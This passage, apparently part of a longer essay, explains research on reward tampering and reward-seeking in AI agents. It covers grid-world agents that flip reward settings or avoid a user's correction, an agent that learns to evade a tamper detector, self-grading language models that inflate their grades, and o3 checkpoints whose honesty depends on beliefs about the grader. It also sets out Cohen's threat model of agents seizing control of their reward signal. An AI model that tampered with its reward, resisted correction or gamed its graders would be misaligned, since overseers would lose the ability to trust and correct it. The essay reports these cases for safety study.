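| Bedroom | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

A robot that maximises its readings settles in the shower. If only the shower is corrupt, it collects a true reward of 0 when it could have had 0.8 in the kitchen. The difference is its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true rewards.

Everitt and colleagues ran this kind of test on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had a reading of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, got stuck on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was at most about 0.03.

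### Why more data and Bayesian reasoning don't help

The robot learns nothing from more visits to the shower, because the reading is 1 whether the shower is wonderful or the sensor is broken. A Bayesian robot could treat the reading as evidence about the true reward instead of as the thing to maximise, but its choice would then depend entirely on how much it distrusted the reading at the start. Suppose it trusts the kitchen's reading, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the shower's reading is false and the shower is worth nothing. The shower then has an expected true reward of 0.9, so the robot still prefers it to the kitchen, and it will never see anything that changes its mind. If it had started with a suspicion of 30 percent, it would choose the kitchen, which would be a mistake if the shower's reading was correct.

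The paper's no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs any world with a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption is adjusted so that every reading stays the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

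This is unsurprising, since a reading that could mean anything carries no information. But the problem remains under much stronger assumptions. Suppose that at most $q$ of $n$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that when $q$ is at least 2, both the agent that maximises readings and the Bayesian agent can still have an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step, close to the maximum of 1. The last column of the table shows such a case. The robot stays in the shower for a true reward of 0.2 while the hall, which has the worst reading, is worth 1, so its regret is 0.8, or $1-1/5$. The Bayesian agent can do this badly because, for almost any prior, it ends up preferring one state, and that state is the worst one in some world consistent with all its readings.

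### Choosing at random among good options

One remedy that needs no extra data is a quantilising agent, an idea the paper takes from Jessica Taylor. The agent explores all the states, picks one at random from those whose reading is above some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. In the five-room house with one corrupt room, a threshold of 0.55 leaves the bedroom, the kitchen and the shower. The robot's expected true reward is then $(0.6+0.8+0)/3$, or about 0.47, which is well below the kitchen's 0.8 but well above the shower's 0.

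The guarantee improves as corrupt states become rarer. If high rewards are plentiful enough that at least $(1-\delta)n$ states have readings above the threshold, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $q/((1-\delta)n)$. Any other choice is truly worth at least $\delta$. The best threshold under these assumptions is $1-\sqrt{q/n}$, and it gives an average regret of at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

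If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents above.

Randomness helps because an optimiser picks the state with the highest reading, and that reading is likely to be inflated. If corrupt states were unrelated to what the agent prefers, choosing at random would not help.

It also matters what the agent randomises over. If a hundred doors lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that picks a door at random will nearly always end up in the shower, while one that picks a room at random has an even chance of avoiding it. Similarly, an agent that can't stay in one place shouldn't pick at random among all high-scoring policies, because they might all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies rewarded in separate sets of states. They say it is for theoretical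 purposes only, since it requires estimating the value of every policy. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

On the 25-tile grid with four goal tiles, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, it averaged only 0.05 to 0.38, less than the 0.45 expected from choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile. Quantilisation therefore suits tasks with many good solutions and few false ones, but not hard problems where the only high scores come from one real solution and several exploits.

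### Judging a state from somewhere else

The robot in the shower can't discover its mistake because it learns about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can receive a reading about another state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should spend its time in the shower.

They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment, or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is again the largest possible number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. If at most one room is corrupt, the robot needs reports on the shower from three rooms, because it couldn't tell which of two conflicting reports was false. Under these conditions, the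 average regret of the same Bayesian agent that failed before shrinks to zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations given in a safe place can meet the condition about safe states. Stories that convey human values can meet the condition about numbers, since an agent can hear a story about a shower almost anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what people want by watching what they do, is a borderline case because a person's action mostly reveals how they rank the states within reach. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which the only informative actions occur in a corrupt state, where the agent systematically misperceives them and concludes that the person wants it to stay there.

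The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. This is plausible for a faulty sensor. The assumption fails if the people answering are wrong about showers, because the robot would then get the same wrong answer in every room.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. They replace rewards with approval, a score for how good an action is given its long-term consequences. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest expected approval at each step, and training ignores later scores. At each step the policy samples two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and only that score changes the policy.

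For example, suppose an agent can pick an apple, which has an approval of 1, or push a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. Let $p$ be the probability of picking the apple. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, picking the apple scores 1 and pushing the button scores 10. The slope from the two-action example at the start is then $-9p(1-p)$, so training favours the button. With decoupling, the agent pushes the button with probability $1-p$ regardless of which action it asks about. A question about the apple therefore gets an average score of $1+10(1-p)$, and a question about the button gets $10(1-p)$. The average bonus is the same for both questions, so it cancels, and the slope is $p(1-p)$, the same as it would be without tampering.

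This is true of each policy-gradient update on average, though the bonus still makes individual updates noisier. A version based on Q-learning needs a further correction. When the policy leans towards the button during training, the agent tends both to push it and to ask about it, so questions about the button often coincide with the bonus. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. In a tiny simulation with the same scores as above, the agent favoured the right action at least 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none without decoupling.

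The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every question. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score for questions about those same actions. For example, if an assistant talked its user into enjoying flattery, the user would then approve of flattery whenever the assistant asked about it.

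### Tests in REALab

Most simulators can't test any of this, because they deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a 3D simulator in which all feedback passes through physical objects in the agent's world. In the main design, the distance between two blocks represents a number, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later one. The simulator also keeps a separate record of how well the agent really does, which the agent never sees.

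In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
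| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Switching to approval, without decoupling, brought most of the improvement. The approval agents were trained to maximize only their next score, so they had no reason to cross a room to reach the blocks, and they tampered only when picking apples brought them close. Decoupling cut tampering by a further half to two thirds, but it made little difference to the true return of the policy-gradient agents, where the gap of 0.3 is within the variation between training runs. In a second task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, and decoupling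 brought no further reduction.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a penalty from a network trained to detect tampering. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Kumar and colleagues saw no tampering by an imitation agent, which copied demonstrated actions sent through the blocks. But it did worse than when the demonstrations came through a secure channel, because an accidental bump changed the number that stood for an action and made the agent copy the wrong one. By contrast, a bump that adds 5 to every approval score leaves the ranking of actions intact.

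The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so it could judge any action instantly and accurately. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and people couldn't answer nearly that many questions. However, Uesato and colleagues point to other approval methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes a human supervisor's job harder, since they have to predict the consequences of actions the agent never took.

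### The written reward as evidence

So far the false readings have come from particular states, but a reward function written by a designer can also be false in situations the designer never thought about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target and tests it on dirt and grass, but forgets that the world also contains lava.

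The robot assumes that the designer probably wrote a reward that worked well in the training environment. Let $w^*$ be the true weights on features such as grass and lava, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the amounts of each feature that a robot following $\tilde w$ would encounter in training. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\right),$$

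where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule combines this with a prior to give the probability of each possible $w^*$.

For example, suppose the engineer had two rewards to choose from. One makes the robot take a detour around some grass, which loses 2 points for the extra time, and the other sends it across four cells of grass. The engineer wrote the first. If each cell of grass truly takes away 1 point, the routes are worth $-2$ and $-4$, and with $\beta=1$ the engineer would write the detour reward with probability 0.88. If grass is harmless, the routes are worth $-2$ and 0, and the probability is 0.12. A robot that initially thought these two cases equally likely should now be 88 percent sure that grass is harmful. Neither route touches lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava stay the same as in its prior, even if the written reward gives lava a weight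 of exactly zero.

The robot then has to act on these beliefs. Suppose it gives equal probability to a lava cell being worth $-10$, 0 or $+10$, and a short cut across one such cell saves 3 points. The short cut gains 3 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The short cut could leave it 7 points worse off than going around, so it goes around.

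In grid worlds where 5 percent of the test cells were lava, robots that planned in this way crossed lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, the robots also coped, heading for a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell but no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, but did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, which could mistake lava for a target.

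This caution would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. The robot also needs a familiar option to choose instead. In the five-room house, if any single reading could be false, every room would have a worst case of zero, so the robot would have no reason to prefer one to another.

The robot cannot infer the true reward if its prior rules out everything close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. The robot considers only weighted sums of these amounts, and probably none of them matches how much people mind each kind of terrain. The experiments also used rewards that the researchers had generated. The model of the designer's mistakes is simple, and a designer who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake would mislead the robot.

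A robot that is unsure about lava could ask its designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the system ask the designer to compare pairs or sets of candidate reward functions. The system picks the candidates to make the answers as informative as possible. They report that this does substantially better than the original inverse reward design method in test environments, and that it can infer a non-linear reward from questions about linear ones.

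### When the agent can steer what it learns

An agent can safely ask questions about its reward if it finishes learning before it starts to pursue that reward. If it learns and pursues the reward at the same time, it may have a reason to choose questions whose answers suit it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and who can ask either the mother or the father. A child rewarded for being a banker easily gets 10, while a child rewarded for being a doctor gets 1.

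Whether this is really learning depends on what the child believes about the parents. Suppose the child knows that they agree, but not on which career. Asking either of them then simply reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a rule that assigns each possible environment $\mu$ a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, such that after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations

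$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which reward function is the right one.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The child will ask the mother, and so chooses a reward function rather than learning one. The process is riggable, meaning that the reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on its policy. Such an agent may even sacrifice reward to influence the outcome. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still asks her, because the 9 points left from being a banker are more than the 1 point from being a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 point more under either reward function.

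An unriggable process removes this motive, because the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does, but it can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will make the swap.

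Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the two conditions are equivalent in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. An uninfluenceable process can still be inaccurate. For example, a child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the child will become a banker whatever anyone says, or if the parents agree on the wrong career.

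## Will a capable agent interfere with its own reward?

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process cannot affect which reward function it ends up with. Most systems, however, get their reward from a program or a person that a capable agent might be able to influence. Everitt and colleagues study when such an agent would have a reason to tamper with its reward, and which designs would remove that reason. Their running example is a small grid world of rocks and diamonds.

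### Two ways to cheat in a grid world

The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent actually receives

$$R=\theta_D\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_R\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where $\theta_D$ and $\theta_R$ are settings stored on tiles of the grid itself. Each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The settings start out the wrong way round, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. A user also stands in the grid and corrects both settings if the agent comes by.

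An agent that maximises its total reward tampers with the reward function by changing both settings to +1, then moves everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it earns 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

In a second version, the agent can tamper with the reward function's input. The agent and the reward function both see only four tiles near the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

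A designer can test a reward function by feeding it any input and checking the number it returns. Testing the link between the world and the input is harder, because the designer would have to arrange the world itself. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to cover the lens, because it needs the view to navigate. It no longer has that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

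Animals have engaged in the first kind of tampering. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre forgot to eat and sleep. A sufficiently capable agent could also tamper this way in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. The agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

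### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues look for incentives to tamper by drawing a causal influence diagram. It has a node for each of the agent's actions, each reward, and everything else that matters, such as the positions of the rocks or the current settings. An arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions to that thing, and from there to a reward.

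In the first grid world, the agent's actions can affect its reward in two ways. They can change the positions of the objects, which is how the designer wants the agent to earn its reward. They can also change the settings, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with them. If no action could affect the settings, that incentive would be gone.

If the diagram is accurate, a missing chain rules out an incentive, no matter how capable the agent is. But the agent may have no incentive even when the chain is present. For example, it would have no reason to change the settings if every state already earned the maximum reward.

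If something affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can benefit from influencing it only by making it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to get a clearer image.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

A designer could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect that a capable enough agent would find ways around most such defences. They would rather remove the agent's incentive to interfere with its reward. One way to do this, which they call current-reward-function optimisation, comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

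At each step, the agent predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to and scores them all with the current reward function, even states that would come after a change to that function. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process at the next step with whatever reward function is in place by then. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ stands for the reward function's settings at that step. The agent described here maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$ instead.

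Suppose the agent considers flipping the diamond setting. With all three objects in the goal area, the new settings would give a reward of 3 per step. But the agent scores that future with the current settings, which give $2-1=1$. Collecting only the rocks scores 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

Whether the agent lets the user correct it depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it predicts that it will follow the new reward function after a correction, it expects that passing the user would lead it to collect the diamond. The current reward function scores the diamond as −1, so the agent walks around the user and collects the rocks. This is an instance of the instrumental argument that Omohundro helped develop.

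Alternatively, the designer can make the agent plan as if it would keep pursuing its current reward function even if the settings changed. The agent then expects to collect rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to take a longer route to avoid them. It walks past, the user corrects the settings, and it collects the diamond.

The table gives the rewards per step for one diamond and two rocks, once each agent has finished moving them.

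| Agent | Behaviour | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the settings and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses the current function and foresees its change of goal | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses the current function and ignores its change of goal | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, the agent that protects its reward function does even worse than the one that tampers, because the function it protects is wrong. Protecting the function would have been useful if its settings had been right and an accident might have flipped them. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice depends on whether it matters more to guard the function against accidents or to let the user change it. Among standard algorithms, Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes of goal, while some variants of SARSA,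 a related algorithm, may take them into account.

An agent that ignores changes to its goal has no incentive to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The first is that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The second is that the function scores only the state of the world, not which reward function the agent will have later.

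### Fake diamonds and wrong settings

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent tampering with inputs. If the current reward function counts the diamonds in a camera image, it gives a picture of a diamond the same score as a real one, and the agent can plan to fill its view with pictures of diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, an idea they take from Bill Hibbard. An agent that has taped pictures to its own lens can know that they are pictures, so its estimate of where the diamonds are doesn't change and the pictures earn no reward. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. If one agent represents 90 percent confidence that the diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), a retrained version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9), and the same reward function would then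 encourage the opposite behaviour.

A reward function could also depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and stops. Such a function always exists if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, but a designer who knew that way of acting could simply program the agent to follow it.

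Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. If the agent trusts the user, it goes to the user as early as possible to find out what to collect. Its incentive to learn more is mostly welcome, but it could lead a capable agent to interrogate people by force. The agent might also ignore a correction it wrongly judged uninformative. Everitt and colleagues would guard against this by having the agent ignore future changes to its learning process, so the user could still replace the process.

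These designs address only tampering. An agent that leaves its reward function and its camera alone will still exploit a bad criterion, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

### The signal and what it stands for

An agent can use its reward function to score possible futures only if it has access to that function when it plans. Many agents instead receive rewards and have to work out what earns them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal stands for.

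Suppose a user presses a key, which sends the agent a reward of 1, whenever the diamond is in the goal area. Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations. It gets reward either when the diamond is in place or when the key sends a signal. The agent can test these by pressing the key while the diamond is somewhere else. If a reward arrives, the first explanation is wrong. But no observation could refute the second, because any reward the agent observes has reached it as a signal.

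A rational agent may run this test even if it thinks the signal explanation is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.8 per step, control of the key would earn 1 per step, and the agent gives the signal explanation a 10 percent probability. The test takes one step and earns nothing if the explanation is wrong. Testing raises the agent's expected total by about 19 when 1,000 steps remain, but lowers it by about 0.5 when only 10 remain. The test is worthwhile when more than 36 steps remain.

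The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the explanation that reward follows the signal.
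4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough ways to act can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to take control of the signal, and the last two suggest that people couldn't stop it. After taking control, the agent could still use more resources to reduce its chance of losing it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy, leaving none for growing food.

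Cohen accepts that the third assumption would probably fail for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. He doubts that this will help much, because economically useful agents generally have to deal with the real world. The fifth might fail if developers sealed the agent and its operator in a box for each episode, but he expects few to do this. He thinks there is at most a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless developers would violate at least one assumption. These figures are one researcher's judgements, written for a prize competition about the risks of AI.

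Cohen also criticises current-reward-function optimisation. He thinks an agent designed this way would build other agents to supply it with whatever observations scored highest. He calls the proposed remedy for false inputs unworkable because he thinks it requires designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues require only that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task and that the reward function can interpret what the agent has learned. They leave to future experiments the question of how easy such reward functions are to design or train.

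### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Both analyses are about agents that try to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms used in the two-action example at the start.

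Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing things like where the trash is and how to grasp it, so the training update strengthens the computations that led from seeing trash to binning it. If nothing in the network was representing the reward, the update had no pursuit of reward to strengthen. Turner compares this to someone enjoying a pizza with friends, where the pleasure makes them more likely to go to the pizza shop again but doesn't make them value pleasure above everything else.

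Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not eventually produce agents that want it, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their goal. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when trash goes into the bin, an agent that cares about trash scores just as well as one that cares about reward.

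Turner adds that a capable robot that cared about binning trash would refuse to press its own reward button, because it would foresee that pressing the button would train it to press it again and that less trash would end up in the bin. The protective agent in the grid world used the same reasoning when it avoided the user. Quintin Pope points out that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. So even if Turner is right that trained agents won't pursue reward, they might still interfere with it.

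An agent might press the button by accident early in training, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Otherwise, the agent can learn to tamper through ordinary reinforcement, as the agents trained on ordinary rewards did in REALab.

Cohen's main reply concerns tasks in which an agent has to discover what earns reward as it goes. One example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must guess where the reward comes from, test its guesses and act on the best one, which Cohen says is what deliberately optimising reward means. An agent that had learned this strategy would have reason to try it elsewhere. One of Turner's defenders answered on Twitter that people approach a new game with prior ideas of what counts as success and then revise them. Cohen considers this a description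 of the same strategy.

He also rejects the comparison with people. In his view, people don't pursue reward at all costs because many of their desires are innate, such as sexual attraction, which begins before any experience could have reinforced it. If so, people's ability to enjoy pizza without becoming obsessed with pleasure is weak evidence of how an agent whose goals all come from reinforcement would behave.

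Cohen's video-game argument shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue whatever a new task rewards, but not that it will prefer the reward signal to the task. A person who works out how an unfamiliar game keeps score doesn't usually want to edit the console's memory, even if they know how. Cohen relies on his third assumption to argue that an agent would prefer the signal, so the dispute is about which explanations of its reward a trained agent considers plausible.

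Turner's argument is weaker for language models. Their pretraining data includes text about rewards, graders and test suites, so they may already be representing the grader when a reward arrives in reinforcement learning, and training can then strengthen that representation. Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't analysed systems that start from a pretrained language model. He also noted that broad training might favour reward-directed thinking, because a habit of working out what gets rewarded helps with more tasks than a specific skill such as solving mazes.

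### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, direct control over their reward. The models did a task and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. "Wireheading" is an older word for tampering with one's own reward, and comes from the experiments on rats.

Africa and Ting first prove when such tampering maximizes return. Suppose one action always earns the maximum reward of 1 and is available in every state, while doing the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step. Taking the first action at every step earns the highest possible return. Doing the task for one step and then acting optimally earns at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ less. This is true regardless of how much the agent values later rewards. A model that can give itself the maximum reward is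 in this position.

The models trained for 500 rounds with a policy-gradient method under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from overconfidence.

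On one-sentence news summaries, the self-rewarded models reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. Models with external rewards reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The self-assigned grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the gap existed without any incentive to inflate the grade. The gap was smaller on tasks with clear answers, such as judging whether film reviews were positive, where it was about 0.20. On single-digit arithmetic, one of the models inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model that tampers with its reward doesn't always stop doing the task.

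These results fit Turner's account as well as Cohen's. The grade is part of the text the model writes, and a policy-gradient update makes high grades more common, as it would any rewarded word. This doesn't require the model to have a concept of reward or to want it. The experiment also makes tampering as easy as possible, because the model has to give a grade in every round. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly.

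### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

To find out whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

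In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. Such reasoning suggests that the model is acting on a belief about its grader, but a model can do this without writing the belief down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Putting claims about the grader in the prompt is also an unreliable test, because models can treat the claims as suspicious.

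Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if some claim about the grader were true. For example, the documents might imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it might be seeking a higher reward from the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents might have made comprehensions more likely just by mentioning them.

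The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite facts. For the first copy, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another authority $D$, such as the developer, prefers its opposite $\neg f$. For the second copy, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's outputs show $f$ rather than its opposite. Suppose the copy whose grader likes comprehensions uses them 80 percent of the time, and the other copy 30 percent. The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. A model that used comprehensions 90 percent of the time in both cases would have a gap of zero, because a fixed taste for comprehensions cancels out.

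They applied this to checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The opposing authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. On three harmless features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

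The same happened in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. In another, it suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task by any means. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on that belief. A developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that graders reward honesty could get a reassuring score that was little guide to its behaviour when it believed otherwise.

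Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures reward-seeking, using two models that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained to hack rewards. For the model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression of how strongly each had learned to hack. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please.

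The original gpt-oss-120b's 33 points show that a model can side with its grader without anyone training it to hack. A single measurement is therefore hard to interpret, and comparisons between checkpoints are more informative. The trend comes from one training run of one model, and the checkpoints predate any safety training, so it doesn't show how the finished model behaves. The measurement also involves retraining the model on the documents, which could change more than the intended belief.

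A large gap also doesn't mean that a model values reward for its own sake, because the definition deliberately includes models that please the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. The gap doesn't directly measure tampering either, since a model can write the kind of code its grader likes without trying to rewrite the grader. Conversely, a model can hack rewards without seeking them, for example by always skipping difficult tests out of habit. The results are evidence against the idea that training is unlikely to produce grader-directed behaviour, but they don't establish that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

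If reward-seeking does grow with training, developers will find it hard to train away, because a reward-seeking model can behave identically to one that shares its designers' aims while being graded. Penalising bad behaviour might then only teach the reward-seeking model more about what the grader penalises.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The calculation about pressing the key suggests that shortening an agent's horizon could be a defence, whatever the agent wants. With few steps left, testing the signal wasn't worthwhile. Cohen also thinks his argument may not apply to short-sighted agents, because the test takes up a larger share of the future they care about. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single step.

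MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action earns an immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, and training maximises

$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A$$

for that action alone, without counting anything the agent earns later. As in REALab, the approval score reflects how useful the action should be for the rest of the task. It therefore encourages planning ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

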